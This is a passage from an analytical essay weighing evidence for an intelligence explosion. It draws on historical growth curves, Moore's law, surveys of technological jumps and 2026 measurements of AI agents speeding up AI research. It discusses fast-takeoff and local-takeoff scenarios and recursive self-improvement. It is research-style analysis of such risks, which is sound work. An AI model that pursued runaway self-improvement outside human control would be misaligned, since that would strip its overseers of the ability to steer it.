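Roodman added random shocks to the model, to allow for events such as the Black Death, and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. Real innovations take time to spread, and when he included natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the economy is unstable and might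 spike or plunge. He thinks AI is the most likely route to another explosion if the long-term pattern continues.

Forecasts from such curves have been wrong before. Von Foerster's group predicted that the human population would become infinite in 2026 and, apparently as a joke, gave the exact date as Friday 13 November. The population growth rate has instead fallen by about half since its peak in 1968.

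Roodman also checked whether the industrial revolution could have been an ordinary fluctuation on his curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and found that output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even though he had by then fitted the model to the earlier growth too. This favours Hanson's view that industry was a break with the past. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower than implied by either Roodman's curve or Hanson's preferred model, in which growth speeds up towards a six-year doubling time.

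An invented example shows why the data have not settled whether growth was smooth or came in steps. Suppose historians have five estimates of an economy's output. One model is a smooth hyperbola, in which output equals 10,000 divided by the number of years left until year 1000. The other has two steps, in which output doubles every 500 years until year 750 and every 75 years after that.

| Year | Smooth curve | Two steps |
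|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 20 | 20 |
| 800 | 50 | 45 |
| 900 | 100 | 113 |
| 950 | 200 | 180 |

The columns never differ by more than 13 per cent, and errors in estimates of ancient populations are often much larger. By year 990, though, output is 1,000 on the smooth curve and 260 with two steps, and by year 1000 it is infinite on the curve and 285 with the steps. An estimate for year 750, when output is 40 on the curve and 28 with the steps, would help most in telling the two apart, but the historians would need to know output to within about 15 per cent.

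### How good the ancient data are

As far as Garfinkel (2020) could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson's series has the same weakness because it uses DeLong's population figures, which come from the same book for this period. Even if accepted, the standard figures don't clearly show that growth accelerated before industry. When Garfinkel estimated B from population data up to 1700, he got a range from −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth (B = 0).

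Paul Christiano, who defended the accelerating curve in the comments, showed how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the estimated population in the year 1. If population grew five-fold between then and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. The usual estimates put that earlier growth at around fifty-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if historians have underestimated the population in the year 1 and it only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundred-fold growth over the earlier period, and most of the acceleration disappears. Christiano thought errors this large were quite plausible.

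Garfinkel also looked at archaeologists' counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, a rough measure of how many people lived in a place. The counts show bursts of growth in different regions, apparently when intensive farming began there. Christiano doubted that such counts can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that the counts were useless for choosing between the two theories.

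The data are so poor that conclusions depend heavily on what one found plausible beforehand. Christiano preferred the smooth curve because it has fewer adjustable parameters. Hanson's preferred model has eight, and a flexible model can fit past data closely without being right. Garfinkel gave more weight to the differences between the economies. Mobile foragers can't accumulate much property, and farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. He thought that a one-off transition around the industrial revolution explained the evidence at least as well as a long accelerating trend, and that there was less reason to expect another explosion than people had supposed.

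I think Garfinkel's criticism is very damaging to any forecast that relies on the exact shape of growth over 10,000 years, including Roodman's date of 2047 and Hanson's doubling time of weeks. It is much weaker evidence that growth will stay as it is. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Roodman accepts that accelerations may come in episodes and may all be over, but he points out that a series of steps can also lead to extreme growth. If each growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last, the one after next could arrive within days.

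### More workers or better minds

Yudkowsky's complaint about false precision, described earlier, is a good objection to Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson has data on at most four transitions, and one of his speed-ups compares growth in brain size with growth in population. We can't tell from a few similar ratios how widely such ratios can vary.

Yudkowsky's other objection is about causes. Hanson expects the next transition to come from software copies of human brains that can work in place of people. His 2008 article argues that these workers would speed up growth because companies could make them much faster than parents can raise children, their cost would fall as computers became cheaper, and a larger computer industry would improve computers faster. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so replacing human labour would affect the whole economy,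 unlike even a spectacular advance in a single industry. Hanson stresses that none of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people.

Yudkowsky thinks this leaves out the most important part. He argues that faster, larger or better-designed minds would be worth more than additional minds of the same kind. No number of chimpanzees can do the work of a human scientist, and a hundred people working for a year can't always match ten people working for ten years. An economy that could buy better minds would do so, and a model that only allows it to buy more minds of the same kind should underestimate growth.

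Hanson replied that leaving these effects out of a model didn't mean he thought they were negligible, and that it is usually impossible to build a model without neglecting important factors. Yudkowsky agreed, but said this omission biases the result in a predictable direction. I think Yudkowsky is right about the model of machine workers, whose growth rates are better read as what copying alone could achieve.

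The extrapolation from growth modes is harder to correct, because Hanson's series already includes a transition in which minds improved. By his figures, the arrival of humans sped up growth 152-fold. Industry sped it up about as much and farming sped it up more, though human brains changed little in either transition. But the 152-fold figure depends on treating the growth of animal brains as the earlier economy, so the comparison can't show that better minds matter no more than better farming. If the figure were sound, the comparison would be a strong answer to Yudkowsky.

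### Models of AI-driven growth

More recent work on AI and growth relies less on extending historical curves. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, still relies on them in part. It defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year, which would double output in under three years. The report also uses history to support a mechanism. For most of the past, more output fed more people, who had more ideas and raised output again. This loop weakened from about 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output directly into more AI workers.

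Standard growth models also produce explosive growth if machines can replace labour very effectively. Davidson adds that growth has sped up greatly before, and that people who don't understand why should give some probability to its happening again. This argument holds up fairly well against Garfinkel's criticism because it relies only on the industrial acceleration, not on the detailed ancient record.

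*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, disputes the mechanism behind explosive growth, arguing that explosive results follow from a "knife-edge" assumption. Once AI replaces all human labour, output depends only on capital (machines and AIs) and can be written as capital to the power α. If α is above 1, output reaches infinity in finite time, but if α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth.

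The mathematics is correct, but "eventually" may be a long way off. If the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output and α is 0.9, capital's growth rate is inversely proportional to capital to the power 0.1, so capital must grow about a thousandfold before its growth rate halves. The knife edge determines whether the model reaches infinity, but an intelligence explosion or an enormous economic boom needs much less growth than that. This objection therefore rules them out only if α is well below 1 or another input, such as land or energy, runs short.

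*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from research effort instead of total output. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the paper estimates that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much as people do, the combined total will grow at close to the AI rate. The paper concludes this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. It predicts slower gains where research needs slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development and particle physics.

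The arithmetic resembles Hanson's, with a small, fast-growing sector overtaking a large, slow one, but the growth rate comes from measurements of AI rather than from the ratio between farming and hunting. History serves mainly as a thought experiment in which the reader imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. Ord's 2026 analysis of intelligence explosions likewise works from the gain in each cycle of improvement and the time a cycle takes. Neither argument would change if historians doubled their estimate of the population in the year 1. Both depend on how much progress additional research produces, and the long record of population and output provides little evidence about that.

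## Moore's law and sudden advances in technology

The computer industry is a good place to study how much progress extra research brings, because transistor counts for chips go back to 1971 and chip companies publish their research budgets. Engineers also use computers to design the next computers, so computing already has a feedback loop a little like the one an intelligence explosion requires.

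### Kurzweil's extrapolation

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) calculated how many calculations per second $1,000 bought on 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. By his figures, this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the last of five technologies on his chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a successor technology, such as three-dimensional circuits, to continue the trend.

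Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. The formula he fitted implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2001, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. The curve steepens throughout, but it doesn't change abruptly when computers match brains. Yudkowsky objected to this in the conversation described earlier, arguing that faster engineers should speed up the trend.

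*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) suggests testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Hanson's growth modes do badly on this test, since industry might have come much later if Europe had lacked coal. Moore's law does well, because it's hard to think of anything except perhaps the absence of a free market that would have broken it while technological civilisation lasted. But Moore's law does worse if one imagines engineers who think ten times as fast.

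Kurzweil included feedback in his model. He assumed that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. He got a shrinking doubling time by also assuming that spending on computers grows exponentially.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

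Yudkowsky offers a deliberately naive extrapolation in the other direction. He supposes that human researchers double the speed of chips every 18 months, and that programs running on those chips then take over the research. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's calculation. The doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months.

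The researchers could also upgrade continuously instead of waiting for each full doubling. Let y be the research time they have experienced, in units chosen so that their speed is e^y. They experience time at a rate equal to their speed, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(c − t), where c is a constant, so their speed is 1/(c − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches c. If chip speed doubles every 18 months of research time, this happens after about 26 months (18 divided by ln 2). That is less than the 36 months it takes when they upgrade only after each doubling, because they benefit from each small gain immediately.

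The roboticist Hans Moravec had already published this model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). The paper also gives a more realistic version, in which people keep working at a steady pace and computers add to their efforts in proportion to computing power. The table follows from his equation if people alone would double chip speed every 18 months.

| Computers' contribution, relative to people's | Pace of progress, compared with people alone | Time left until infinite speed |
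|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent faster | about 10 years |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent faster | about 5 years |
| 100 per cent | twice as fast | 18 months |

The smooth record of Moore's law is poor evidence against an intelligence explosion. People did most of the thinking behind that progress, and even ten years before an explosion, someone measuring chip speeds would notice nothing unusual.

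Moravec's model explodes and Kurzweil's doesn't because Kurzweil assumes that each new piece of knowledge adds a fixed amount to computing power, while Moravec assumes that each piece multiplies it. For example, one discovery might halve the work a program has to do, and another might double the number of circuits that fit on a chip. Moravec admits that his assumption is too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. But he found that computing power still becomes infinite if it grows only as the square of knowledge. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) covers hyperbolic growth in general, in which a quantity grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself above 1. With a power of 1.1, reaching infinity takes ten times as long as with a power of 2.

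Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to a later book, he works through equations that reach infinity but rejects them because matter and energy are finite and because past trends fit his own curve. Neither reason is strong. A physical limit determines where growth must stop, not how fast it can go beforehand, and human engineers produced all the past trends. Yudkowsky estimates that physics would allow thinking at least a million times as fast as a brain's, partly because nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, which the naive series completes in just under 36 months.

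### Harder ideas and slow factories

The naive series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have paid for. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, while research effort rose 18-fold. The rise is 8-fold by their most conservative measure and 352-fold if they count only Intel and AMD. (Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending.)

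Bloom and colleagues also note that people in the industry often treat the next doubling as a target. Moore's law may therefore have held steady because companies were willing to spend whatever the next doubling required.

An 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is a serious problem for a company's budget, but it is only about 14 per cent more effort for each doubling. In the naive series, the researchers become twice as fast each time and have 14 per cent more work to do, so each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the whole series takes 56 months, compared with 48 if the work never got harder. The doublings would stop getting faster only if each needed at least twice as much research as the last, which would have raised research effort about three-million-fold over the same 43 years. Yudkowsky makes a similar point by citing Carl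 Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

More transistors do not necessarily make researchers faster. The speed at which processors carry out sequential steps stopped following its old trend in 2004, so better chips may mainly allow more AI researchers to work in parallel. Larger teams duplicate some of their work. Bloom and colleagues account for this in one version of their calculation, where doubling the number of researchers produces about 1.7 times as much useful research. The same adjustment lengthens the naive series to about 70 months, which is still finite.

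Factories and experiments are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months, with 15 months of thinking and 3 months of building and testing, and only the thinking speeds up. The doublings then take 18 months, 10.5, 6.75, 4.9 and so on, approaching 3. Computer speed never becomes infinite, but it ends up doubling six times as often as before. If thinking accounts for only 3 of the 18 months, the doubling time never falls below 15 months, and the change would hardly matter. We can't use the history of Moore's law to choose between these cases, because thinking speed stayed the same throughout.

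Yudkowsky argues that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AIs began to design them. This is reasonable if the difficulty lies in finding new ideas. But factory delays already exist and will hold back progress once thinking becomes fast enough, so no coincidence is needed.

### Looking for jumps

Some technologies have suddenly advanced far beyond their past trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, ship sizes and book production. The team gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, then chose cases without a formal procedure (AI Impacts, 2019).

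The team measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. For trends that looked exponential, the team assumed the record had been rising by a constant percentage each year instead of a constant amount.

The team found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a hundred years. But many came from sparse or erratic data, where nobody could have predicted the next value with confidence. Only 14 of the 39 larger jumps clearly departed from an established trend, and ten events caused those 14.

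| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
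| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looks for the causes of these jumps. The aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes could not cross nonstop until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were four times as fast as liners. Years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes therefore appeared as a single jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. Grace thinks people following the speed of rockets could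 have foreseen the similar jump in 1957.

The size of a jump also depends on the measure. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but the size of British warships had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, which is a good reason to be wary of extrapolating hyperbolic trends.

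### Whether the jumps give a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump, because the team was looking for jumps.

Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged, mostly from their entries, that 12 had made a big jump. He guessed that a third of these, or 8 per cent of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Wikipedia's editors may still favour inventions that arrived dramatically, and Sempere suspects that his own interest in jumps made him see too many. He also says his estimates might apply only while humans do the research.

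The estimated chance of a jump also depends on how many measures matter. On average, AI Impacts found about one clear jump of a century or more per trend every thousand years, which is a chance of about 0.1 per cent a year. But as a commenter on Sempere's essay pointed out, AI could jump in reasoning, writing or programming, and any of these might be important. With 50 independent measures, the chance that at least one jumps is about 5 per cent a year.

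The study is better evidence against sweeping claims, since it shows that technology doesn't always improve gradually but that famous inventions often don't produce a sudden improvement. It found no sudden improvement in American syphilis deaths after penicillin, or in computer chess ratings between 1984 and 2018.

Jumps also seem more common in some kinds of measure than in others. Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in 16 measures of product features, such as the size of ships. Six measures of how well a product did its main job had two jumps, both shorter than a century. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. This is close to Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff, though six measures are not much support for it.

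### Feedback and jumps

Explosives had improved only about fourfold per kilogram in a thousand years when the atomic bomb arrived in 1945, about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The bomb also depends on a chain reaction, a form of feedback, like the Chicago pile that Yudkowsky used as an illustration. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) argues that the jump came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, which is far more concentrated, and not from the chain reaction, since older explosives used chain reactions too. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI to this change of energy source.

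The first atomic bombs may not have made explosive energy cheaper. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates, in 2014 dollars, that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while the same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Although the atomic bomb represented 7,000 years of progress in one measure, the United States' monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

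Physicists and engineers had to design each new nuclear bomb, because a chain reaction multiplies neutrons without improving the bomb's design. Computers do help to improve computers, but over decades that feedback produced a steady trend rather than an explosion. Even together, Moore's law and the bomb are therefore not a precedent for a sudden intelligence explosion. In a true precedent, the feedback itself would cause a sudden break from the trend, as it does in Moravec's equations once computers do most of the research. None of AI Impacts' ten events happened that way.

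## How the analogies fare against the record of machine learning

The analogies can now be compared with fourteen years of rapid progress in machine learning since 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. An observation from those years supports an analogy only if some rival analogy made it less likely. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to improve for years before anything dramatic happened, so the improvement alone favours neither view.

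### Generality came early

In 2008 Yudkowsky described to Hanson an AI that would start as a hand-written program, reach a critical point and then rewrite itself. Developers instead built general systems with deep learning, training large neural networks on a great deal of data. In September 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued" to Hanson.

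He didn't count this as a point for his opponents. He had been confident only that an AI well above John von Neumann's level would improve itself enormously, and was unsure about anything lower. He took deep learning as a sign that reality could be more extreme than the part of his forecast he was sure of. He also distinguished between rapid gains that developers get by adding computing power or training time and rapid gains that an AI makes by improving itself. The 2010s provided examples only of the first kind.

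The order of events still counts against using early humans as a timetable for AI. In evolution, general intelligence came last, and the species that had it soon dominated the others. GPT-3 was already somewhat general in 2020, when it could write essays, translate and produce simple programs but was far too unreliable to run anything. Christiano's argument implies this order, since developers who want generality can get a weak form of it early. This order is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's own view, because by 2021 he also found it plausible that AI would become general while it was still cruder than a chimpanzee's brain.

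### What weaker systems were worth

Christiano expected AI below human level to be valuable, and it has been. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 the annual rate was 8-fold. Christiano had guessed that revenue from Codex would double every year. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, though it had hardly changed in two months.

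The rising growth rate can be explained without a feedback loop. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so their total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it increases. If one company starts with 9 units of revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 unit and grows it tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The same arithmetic applies when one of Hanson's growth modes overtakes another.

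Gallup found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

This is strong evidence against the view that AI would remain a toy until it became overwhelming. It counts less against Yudkowsky's view, because he had allowed for Codex either to succeed quickly or to stagnate. Revenue is also still far below the trillions of dollars that he said his model nearly ruled out. Christiano's formal test, which is based on how quickly world output doubles, has barely begun. OpenAI's $50 billion is less than 0.05% of world output, so even if customers get many times the value they pay for, the effect on world output is small.

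### Smooth trends and abrupt scores

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to do many different tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says this length doubles every four months, or grows eightfold in a year.

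The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and found that the best score on it rose 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the first models trained to reason at length and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers reward its successes. This acceleration happened without any single model scoring far above the trend.

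The nearest thing to a jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points above the company's best model of two months earlier, on an index that had been rising by about 16 points a year. That is six months of progress in two, which put the model about four months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more, a demanding standard for such a young field, but four months is small by almost any standard. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone can be read as showing a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading no longer fits once the company's unreleased models are included, because progress appears to have sped up more generally.

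Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, but the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

A steady improvement can produce a leap like this. If each problem on a test requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 63 per cent of the time passes about 1 per cent of the problems, and one that gets each step right 96.5 per cent of the time passes 70 per cent. Tests also have a life cycle, with almost all the visible progress coming in the middle, however the underlying ability is changing. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this with a multiple-choice test called MMLU. GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.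 GPT-3 reached 43.9 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023. Scores then rose slowly to 90.2 per cent in 2025, close to the ceiling of about 93 per cent set by errors in some of the questions.

This explanation gives Christiano only limited support, because Yudkowsky never denied that the underlying skills might improve smoothly. He argued that a mind can be almost useless for a job that a slightly better one can do, and success on the ten-step test follows this pattern. If running a research project is like passing such a test, a smooth rise in reliability could still lead to a sudden change in what AI can do alone.

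The smooth trends also leave a lot out. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Loss has fallen at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not measure anything that models learn later, and much of the recent emphasis has been on reinforcement learning. METR's original tasks mostly had answers that a computer could check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended ones. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

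Byrnes argued that open-ended progress depends on telling good ideas from bad ones without an outside check, and this weakness is close to the one he described. The results don't show whether such judgement will improve gradually or suddenly, so Christiano's expectation of smooth progress has done well on checkable tasks but is largely untested on the rest.

### How far the leaders are ahead

Yudkowsky thought one project could pull far ahead of the others, while Hanson expected innovations to spread. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, and the leading closed models are American.

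So far this supports Hanson fairly strongly. Chimpanzees could never acquire the genes behind human brains, but a company in another country can match most of a leader's progress within a few months. Anthropic evidently worries that its rivals could use its methods. It removed much of the evidence from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which quotes the company's explanation that the material "could accelerate other AI developers".

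Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use, and the companies have better ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers can. The true lead over open models must therefore be longer than three months, though outsiders can't calculate by how much. But at least four companies have strong internal models, and a local takeoff requires one project to get far ahead of all the others.

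A given lag would matter more if progress sped up. With task lengths doubling every four months, a rival three months behind can handle tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader's. If they doubled every two months, that would fall to about 35 per cent.

### AI doing AI research

AI has begun to work on its own design, which no mind in the older precedents did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October this had risen to $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

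The agents are also succeeding more often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October they completed, without any help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

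The 46 per cent does not measure k. If agents did 46 per cent of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.85 times as fast (1 divided by 0.54). The actual figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and in September OpenAI noted that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents wrote. More fundamentally, a success rate describes one generation of AI, while finding k requires knowing how much an improvement in this generation adds to the improvement in the next.

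Kaplan writes that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, have driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

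This counts against treating Moore's law as the main precedent for AI, as Kurzweil did, because his chart tracks only how much computing a dollar buys. It also makes a fast feedback loop more plausible, since developers can change an algorithm far sooner than they can build a chip factory. But Kaplan's statement concerns where progress came from, not who produced it. Human researchers with no AI assistance could have made the same discoveries, and k would then have been zero. (He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the loop may not run on algorithms alone.)

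### Why a doubled pace is not k

METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the effect of feedback. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

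Even if we were certain that AI had doubled the pace of progress, k could still be one half. Suppose that people alone produce one unit of progress a month, and that each unit improves the AI enough for it to add half a unit more. That half unit leads to another quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches two units. Progress therefore levels off at twice its old pace, as the reaction in Fermi's pile leveled off before the pile became critical.

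Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop. His equivalent of k is χa/σ, where a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and other development delays, and σ is how much harder the gain makes the next one. If a gain could raise research productivity by 20 per cent, three-quarters of that benefit survives and the next gain is 10 per cent harder to find, the ratio is 1.5. Hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds everything up but leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio can also pass 1 before anyone notices, because growth just above that threshold looks much like ordinary progress.

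The cause of Anthropic's speed-up is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, which is separate from training compute. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Tripling progress then takes 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but 4.2 times as much if it doubles. He estimates that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

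The fastest proposed explosions rely on software improvements while the stock of computers hardly changes. In that case, Anthropic could not repeat the part of its speed-up that came from buying hardware. In a model of the whole economy, AI could fairly be credited with that part too, because it made the extra computers worth buying.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than their results. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates about tenfold, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff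 informally report a 12-fold gain. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this only that the gain exceeds twofold, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree even with that.

Cotra presents the tenfold figure as alarming because labour that has already grown so fast may keep growing. It is also a sign that the feedback loop is inefficient. If ten times the effective labour only doubles the pace of progress, slow experiments and harder problems offset most of the gain.

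Cunningham and colleagues make the most direct attempt to estimate the missing number. They calculate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent, and they think it has been rising. But they published in September, before METR's study, and relied on engineers' own reports of how much AI sped up their work. For a better estimate, they ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates computing power, which would fill some of these gaps.

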